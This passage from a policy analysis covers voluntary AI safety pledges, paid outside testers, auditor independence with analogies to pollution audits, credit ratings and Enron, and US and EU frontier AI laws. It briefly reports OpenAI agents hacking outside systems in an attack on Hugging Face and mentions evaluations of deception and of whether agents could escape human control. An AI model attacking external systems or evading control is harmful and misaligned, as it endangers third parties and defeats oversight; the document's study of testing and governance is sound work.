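At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. A framework explains which risks a company would find intolerable, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model comes close to posing them. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked companies about their progress for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said the work was still in progress. The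 Chinese company Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu AI, had not published a framework.

Publishing a framework costs little, and a company can later rewrite it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed a provision from its framework without noting the removal in the document's list of changes.

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks within the limits they had set, which could cost them a great deal. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Neither company has defined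 what would trigger such a pause.

Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race gives a reason for this retreat. A company that pauses alone gives up its lead, and the less careful rival that overtakes it may cause the disaster the pause was meant to prevent. A conditional pledge avoids that problem, but it has no effect until somebody organises the agreement it depends on.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

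In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It also set up a team for this work under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never came close to giving it 20%.

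OpenAI gave a different account to US senators a few months later. It said it had committed to spend at least 20% of its computing resources on safety over several years, and that this commitment had always covered work across the company. The original announcement partly supports both accounts. In it, OpenAI called the new team its main research bet on the problem, but also said it expected other teams to contribute.

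The two descriptions can imply very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. Using 20 of them over four years would average five units a year. If the company used 500 units in a later year, five units would be 1% of that year's computing, whereas 20% would be 100 units. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. A fifth of that would have been $1 billion, twice the cost of its final training runs.

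OpenAI hasn't published figures that would settle the dispute. The testimony from inside the company is fairly strong evidence that the team didn't receive 20%, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on safety elsewhere.

### The latest independent grades

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, using evidence available by 3 June. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six categories.

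| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Eight of the nine companies got better grades for sharing information than for risk assessment, the category that covers testing, and Meta got the same grade for both. This is roughly what one would expect if companies do more of what is cheap. The comparison is loose because the two categories use different indicators.

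The grades depend on the experts' judgement and mostly on public evidence, so a company that tests well but publishes little will score badly. The institute also has its own political position. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. That indicator measures agreement with a campaign more than the quality of a company's safety work, though it can't explain an F on its own. The evidence also predates most of the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders.

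### What outside testers can see and publish

Four of the five companies that answered the institute's survey had commissioned outside tests of their leading model before releasing it; the fifth, Z.ai, had commissioned none. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-5.5 to US and British government institutes and to several private groups, which looked for skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Google DeepMind and Meta also used several testers. Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute in its answer and referred to its own published reports for the rest.

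Companies have given testers more access than ordinary customers get. OpenAI let some testers use a version of its model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. Both limited how much testers could use the models, but set the limits higher than those for the public.

Publication is more restricted. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a model's release, and OpenAI decides what goes into its own report on the model. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of the testers' findings and has the final say on what it includes. These rules protect trade secrets, but they also let a company leave out embarrassing results. The outside tests of GPT-5.5 also finished too late to prevent harm from internal use, because OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely.

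Anthropic went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), announcing that six METR employees now had access similar to its own staff's. The company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR employees to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only advise and publish.

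Even a limited power to redact can matter a lot. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, so readers could see the conclusion but had to trust METR's judgement.

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026): METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Scope can matter as much as redaction. The scope of the Hugging Face investigation, for example, excluded the agents' training.

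Permission to test is also of limited use if too few people can do the work. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but declined to evaluate it directly, partly for lack of capacity. Apollo Research tested models for three of the four companies that commissioned outside tests. If more companies allow outside testing, they may have to compete for the same few testers.

### The White House accord

The most recent promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. In the one-page document, the companies promised to control and monitor their models, hire an outside auditor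 to assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of board members review the auditor's reports.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to take three steps by 31 December:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
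- hire an external auditor;
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

Each company should also have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. In the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

The accord does not legally bind the companies. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord gives the companies a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for the audit itself. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the companies' controls are supposed to monitor.

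A company could meet the December deadline cheaply. The least demanding audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale costs up to about $600,000. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Some signatories may not need to do anything new, since METR and others already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

The accord counts as voluntary because no law required anyone to sign it and there is no penalty for breaking it. But the companies were under pressure. In June 2026 Trump had created a voluntary 30-day government review of new models before release, which gave officials no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Officials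 then asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while they assessed it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). A company that refused to sign the accord would have risked offending an administration that had recently stopped a rival from selling its best model.

### A standards body for the industry

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed setting up a body to test advanced models before release. The talks became public in September 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces them to an essay published in July by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. He proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers. Elon Musk has suggested instead that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models.

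A shared body could solve the problem of each company waiting for another to pay for tests. In the earlier example of a $10 million test worth $4 million to each of five developers, a fee of $2 million each would leave every developer $2 million better off. A common testing period would also delay all members' releases equally, so a careful company would fall less far behind its competitors.

American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. But a voluntary AI body couldn't stop a member from leaving when a test delayed an important release, and developers who never joined would gain from the members' delays. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can't change companies' behaviour by itself. She wants agreed measurement standards, a way to tell the people affected about failed checks,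 and a duty to fix what testers find.

### What companies disclose about safety spending

No leading AI company appears to publish what share of its research spending goes to safety or testing. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai as far as the available data allow, but only into computing, staff and other costs. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, only Z.ai gave a number ("10+").

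The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. It plans to support independent testing, among other things. But these sums also cover medical research and are separate from OpenAI's own research budget, so we can't tell from them how much the company spends on testing its models.

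A published percentage for safety spending would mean little unless the company defined what it counted as safety. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company with a $5 billion research budget might spend $27 million, or about 0.5%, on the large testing programme described earlier. If it also counted $1 billion of work on following instructions, it could claim to spend more than 20% on safety.

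### Self-interest or fear of regulation?

Companies may pay for voluntary checks because the checks benefit them directly. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* presents Anthropic's focus on safety as a commercial advantage. Finding a dangerous fault before it harms someone could also help companies avoid a lawsuit. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

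Self-interest doesn't always lead companies to act on what they find. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts how the New York Times revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The company had the information at little extra cost, but acting on it would have slowed development. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on expanding AI will exceed $7 trillion over five years. Companies will have to outpace their rivals to earn that money back.

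The other explanation is that companies expect regulation and hope to prepare for it, shape it or make it seem unnecessary. The Future of Life Institute noticed that five American developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, even as four of them retreated from their promises to pause. The accord's signatories also accepted that its steps might one day become law. When the signatories set their December deadlines, three bills were before Congress that would establish official testing and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

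Expected regulation can't account for all the differences between companies. Mistral is based in France, where the European Union's AI law applies, and came last in the index. Anthropic and xAI are both American but received very different grades. Managers' own beliefs and customers probably explain part of that gap.

Companies' support for binding rules is also hard to explain as an attempt to avoid them. OpenAI has backed a proposal in Congress to make frontier developers accept embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants a law that would slow his own company. A developer that already pays for checks has a good reason to want its rivals to pay too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly interprets Anthropic's share-sale filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will take other steps to slow down only if the whole industry does.

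Within weeks, Anthropic did more than that by postponing training of its next model and adopting a 14-day wait before using new models in research. In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns. These decisions were more expensive than hiring a tester, and no law required them. But customers, investors and politicians were all following AI accidents closely at the time, so it is hard to tell which of these groups the companies had in mind, or whether their managers were just worried.

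Companies' contracts with their new auditors should provide better evidence of their motives. A company that mainly wants to satisfy the White House can buy a short, narrow audit and keep the results private. A company that wants to find dangerous faults before customers or a court find them has a reason to pay for a longer audit and let the auditors examine models it uses only internally.

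## Who pays outside testers, and does the source of the money change what they find?

Under the White House accord, AI companies will choose and pay their own outside auditors. In other industries, this arrangement has often led auditors to report what their clients wanted to hear. Several of the best-known AI testers refuse companies' money for that reason and rely on donations. They still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, which gives the companies influence over them.

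### What companies give testers

OpenAI offers to pay every outside organisation that assesses its models, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It can pay in cash, API credits (free or prepaid use of its models) or both, and some testers decline payment. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a tester who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. Published extracts from the contracts show that the terms are confidential, so outsiders usually can't find out how much a tester received.

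METR takes no payment from AI companies. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's US tax filings, shows revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, with 99.7% from contributions and none from fees for services. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, made an early large grant, of which METR's share was about $17 million, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. METR also lists several foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters, and it earns a small amount from technical work for the European Union's AI Office.

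METR accepts free use of companies' models. The roughly $400,000 in credits it used in the Hugging Face investigation equaled nearly 5% of its total spending in 2024. Credits are probably less corrupting than cash, because a tester can't pay salaries with them. But a company can stop providing them, and if a model isn't on sale yet, the tester can't buy access elsewhere.

AVERI, the auditing non-profit, has similar rules. It took no compensation for its double-blind test of a Google model, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, but accepts donations from more junior staff and credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the $7.5 million AVERI had raised by its launch in January 2026 included money from AI company employees, who, according to Brundage, know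 about the industry's hidden problems.

METR used to accept donations from employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and together provided less than half of its funding, according to a forum post by its founder, Beth Barnes (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). It now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier developer makes or directs. The stricter rule is easier for outsiders to trust, but it excludes some of the people who know most about the risks and can best afford to give.

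In December 2024, Apollo Research was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year, and it reported that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can pursue a social mission as well as profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It has raised money from investors to build software that monitors AI agents, and plans to sell first to the companies that are furthest ahead in developing or using agents.

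Apollo could therefore test a model for a company that also buys its software. It has put the product team in a separate part of the organisation and reserved board seats for directors independent of Apollo and its funders. These precautions should help, but Apollo would still lose money if a harsh report led a large customer to leave.

### Donors, governments and hospitals

Philanthropic funding has grown quickly. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025, and Epoch AI's *Funders* records another grant from it of $22.7 million in October 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, which tests the safeguards on AI models as part of its research, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival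 and Flourishing Fund. Both organisations also do other research, so not all of this money pays for testing.

Some of these donors have also invested in AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt as participants. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz is one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. There is no public evidence that any of them has asked a tester to favour Anthropic. Still, a tester that refuses an AI company's money may have a financial link to that company through the tester's donors.

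Donors may also have a stake in how much testing is done. AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, a summary of Fortune's report on AVERI's launch, lists the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom among AVERI's donors. The AI Underwriting Company works on insurance for AI, and Fathom campaigns for private bodies to verify AI systems. Both would benefit if audits became common. Donors who fear AI could make a tester reluctant to report that a model is safe, so donations can bias results in either direction.

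The UK government is one of the largest funders. Its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. That is about $88 million (at $1.33 to the pound), more than six times METR's income in 2024. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has far less. Taylor, who helped set up the American effort in 2023, writes that his team needed to work inside the leading companies but lacked the money and access.

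Governments also pay private testers. For example, the UK institute hired Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. This lets a government use skills it lacks and gives the tester a client that doesn't sell AI models.

Companies and public bodies that buy AI systems pay for tests too. Hospitals, for example, have reason to test a tool that worked elsewhere, because it may perform badly with their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high profit margins were more likely to have run these checks, so patients at poorer hospitals may get less protection.

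One such check found a medical tool less accurate than its developer had reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) used records from the University of Michigan's hospital to test a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the tool gave the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Its developer, Epic, had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert level the researchers studied, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Differences in patients and in the definition of sepsis may explain part of the gap, so the gap doesn't measure how much Epic's interests affected its figures.

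Testing by buyers is also wasteful if each one repeats the same work. If 1,000 hospitals each spent $30,000 on evaluating the same tool, they would spend $30 million. A shared evaluation costing $1 million, followed by a $5,000 local check at each hospital, would cost $6 million. Someone would have to organise the shared evaluation, and a hospital that hadn't contributed could still read the results.

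### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions several times a year and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly selected about half to follow new rules:

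- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fee set in advance.
- Other technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they were choosing convenient numbers rather than making honest mistakes.

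Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems during the trial also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

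The trial is strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers also changed who chose the auditors and introduced checks on their work. If a central fund had paid the auditors but factories had still chosen them, the auditors would have kept much of their incentive to please the factories.

Checks on auditors may matter as much as the source of their fees. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market in which careful auditing costs more than careless auditing, and AI companies behave safely only if they see that their auditor is careful. If careful auditing costs $1 million and the government gives every auditor $2 million, a careful auditor keeps $1 million and a careless one keeps $2 million, so auditors have no reason to be careful.

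Paying auditors only for the failures they catch can make matters worse. Companies that face a careful auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nothing and loses $1 million. The paper recommends paying auditors unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. In this example, a careless auditor would lose its $2 million whenever the government discovered a missed failure, so careful auditing would pay better if the government discovered more than half of such failures. A government that wants honest auditors therefore still needs enough expertise to check some of their work itself.

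### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's followed a few years later, in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the delay to compare the two systems.

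While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase came where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as on bonds likely to bring in high fees. This study isolates the effect of who pays better than the Gujarat trial does, though it was not a randomised experiment and a higher rating is not necessarily wrong.

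Credit rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Much of this was due to poor models of the housing market, so the figure overstates the effect of who paid. But banks could go to another agency if they disliked a rating, so the agencies had little reason to look for faults in their own models.

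Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had a further conflict because it also worked for Enron as a consultant. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in a single year. Andersen sometimes audited arrangements it had helped to design, and it could have lost the consulting work as well as the auditing in a dispute over the accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of hiding debts and overstating profits, and Andersen soon collapsed too.

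The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. Andersen could easily have survived losing Enron as a client, and it had far more to lose from a ruined reputation. But for the partners who handled the account, Enron was an important source of income and status. A rule that limits how much a tester depends on any one client may therefore not be enough if the staff who write the report still benefit from keeping that client happy.

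After Enron, American law stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but companies still pay for their own audits. Financial auditing now works well enough for investors to rely on it, but auditors have legal duties and inspectors check their work. Even with these protections, which AI testing mostly lacks, inspectors keep finding financial audits that follow the procedure without looking hard for problems.

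### Why access can matter more than fees

A factory in Gujarat couldn't refuse an audit, so changing who chose and paid the auditor removed most of the factory's influence over the audit. An AI company that dislikes a tester's report can usually refuse to give the tester access next time, even if a charity pays the tester's salary. For a tester that exists to study the most capable models, losing access could be worse than losing a fee, because donors can replace the money but can't provide access to an unreleased model.

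METR has been unusually open about this pressure. It took no fee from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside those companies could escape human control. METR let each company withdraw without the public finding out, until the company approved the use of its confidential information. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and objected to redactions only when it thought they were fairly important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither fully defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

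METR stands by the report, and its agreements did not let companies veto publication. But METR says its need for good working relationships influenced some decisions about which claims to leave out. Readers can't tell what the report would have contained without that influence, though a careful researcher might have left out weak claims anyway. Letting companies withdraw secretly could also have biased the report, because if the company with the worst safeguards had withdrawn, the report would have described only the others.

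The investigators of the Hugging Face incident faced the same problem. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report contained more than 100. But access also improved the inquiry. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises, and invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

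Personal ties can create conflicts too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined the board after the investigation had ended. The article also mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. The field is small, and people who have built frontier models are often the best qualified to test them, so a ban on such ties would exclude many capable testers. Requiring disclosure and a waiting period between jobs would exclude fewer.

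Evidence from pollution and bond ratings suggests that AI testers whom companies choose and pay will tend to be too lenient. Nobody has measured this effect in AI. It may be smaller for a benchmark with fixed scoring than for a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable, because a biased tester has less room to adjust the result. But the tester can still choose an easier benchmark or stop looking for problems sooner.

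Rechecking an AI test is also harder than rechecking emissions in Gujarat, where a second technician could visit the same chimney. A second team needs access to the same version of the model, which the company may have changed. A funder that wanted accurate reports would therefore have to secure the right of access for that team and ask the company to keep the tested version.

### Other ways to pay

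Brundage and colleagues recommend urgent research on alternatives to the auditee-pays model but don't endorse any, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The table compares five alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who bears the cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | An independent fund | AI companies together | Companies leave, or influence the fund's board |
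| Company pays but doesn't choose | A regulator, or a random draw | The company being tested | Too few qualified testers; the company restricts access |
| Fees paid to a regulator | The regulator | AI companies, and often taxpayers too | The regulator comes to depend on the industry |
| Public testing | The government does the testing | Taxpayers | Low budgets, political pressure, lack of access |
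| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | AI companies, through premiums | Insurers refuse cover, or cover only part of the harm |

Companies would pass some of these costs on to customers under any of the arrangements they pay for.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million on annual spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set standards for testers, and choose and pay them. Testers would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

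Even the smallest contribution would give the fund $10 million, enough for at least 16 audits at the lowest of the four assurance levels, or one two-month investigation of the kind METR has priced. The total would grow with the industry. If the industry spends the $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs forecasts over five years, the fund would receive $3.5 billion, or $700 million a year. This is eight times the UK institute's budget and probably more than today's small group of testers could spend well.

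But capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its chips may have little capital spending, while the cloud company that bought the chips has a lot. Charging developers for all the computing they use, owned or rented, would avoid this problem, but it would require them to report figures that many keep secret.

A voluntary fund would depend on companies choosing to keep paying. If one company supplied a third of the money and threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund's managers would face much the same pressure as a tester with one large client. Taylor objects to Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded standards body partly for this reason, since it would put measurement inside the institutions being measured. Requiring companies by law to contribute would remove the threat to leave, and keeping their representatives off the board would further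 reduce their influence.

Brundage has suggested a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select", according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. This is close to the system in the Gujarat trial, and it avoids dividing costs between companies, since each pays for its own test. It works best when there are many qualified testers. Specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI, and several of these organisations focus on a single type of risk. If only two groups can test a model for deception and one is busy, choosing the tester at random offers little protection. The company could also hinder a tester it didn't choose by supplying documents slowly.

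Drug companies have long paid fees to regulators. A company that asks the US Food and Drug Administration to approve a new drug usually pays more than $4 million, and the agency's own staff review the evidence. The company can't look for a more lenient reviewer, and taxpayers don't have to cover the whole cost. But the agency negotiates its goals, including target times for reviews, with the industry before Congress renews the fee programme every five years. An AI regulator that relied on similar fees could come under pressure to test quickly.

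Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommend funding audits with a mixture of industry fees and public money. They compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves when failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In aviation, officials help design the checks, collect evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and officials oversee them.

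The most dangerous AI models have all four of these features, so the paper recommends that governments be directly involved in testing them, particularly when testers need to examine a model's internals. Private testers under public supervision could handle more routine work. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The nine cases show how governments have divided the work but not which division worked best, so they are stronger evidence that public testing is feasible than that it is better than private testing.

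Public testers don't have to please a client, but they can face political pressure. A minister who wants to attract AI investment may not welcome a damning report about a leading company, and a later government can cut the testers' budget. Publishing their methods and results would make such pressure easier to notice, although tests for skills such as building weapons have to stay partly secret.

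The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory insurance over proposals to let developers select and pay licensed verifiers. Under compulsory insurance, insurers would choose the testers. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would charge too little and then have to pay the claims, so it would have reason to hire strict testers and to offer lower premiums to developers who did well.

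Many insurers don't want to insure AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some policies, though AIG said it then had no plans to use the exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Some insurers do cover narrower risks, such as an AI product that performs worse than its maker promised.

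AI failures are hard to insure because one faulty model can harm thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $130 million. If every claim depends on the same flaw in the same model, it may pay nothing for 99 years and $10 billion in the next. The average is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs enormous reserves and has no past claims to estimate the risk from.

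Insurers usually respond by limiting how much they will pay, which weakens their reason to fund tests. The test in the earlier example cost $10 million and was worth $100 million to society because it made a $100 billion accident less likely. To an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion, a hundredth of the harm, the same test is worth only $1 million. That insurer would pay for tests for common, moderate losses and leave others to fund tests for the worst risks.

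The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. When an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, the law requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute, up to a limit. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to pay for tests of one another's models. Independent testers would probably have to run those tests, because few companies would show an unreleased model to a competitor.

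## What do laws require, and who bears the cost?

Laws require the largest developers to assess their own models and publish summaries of the results, and Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor. Lawmakers have mostly chosen this approach over pooled funds and compulsory insurance. The developers pay, but an audit costs so little compared with their revenue that their customers and investors will hardly notice. The same audit would be a serious expense for a small company, which is why the American laws exempt small companies from the main duties.

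### What frontier developers must do

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws covering models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Their main duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whatever the developer's revenue.

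| Law | Required check | Who does it | Who pays | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Risk assessments, with published summaries | The developer | The developer | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Risk assessments, with published summaries | The developer | The developer, plus a share of the regulator's costs | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance | An auditor hired by the developer | The developer, plus a share of the state's costs | January 2028 |
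| EU AI Act | Evaluation of models with systemic risk | The developer, with outside evaluators under a voluntary code | The developer; taxpayers for official tests | August 2025 |

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that under California's approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. They think the state will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

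The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. The Act doesn't set a minimum level of outside involvement, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that there was none.

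New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escaping control. A chatbot that gives many people slightly bad medical advice falls outside this definition, so these laws do little to make developers test for such failures.

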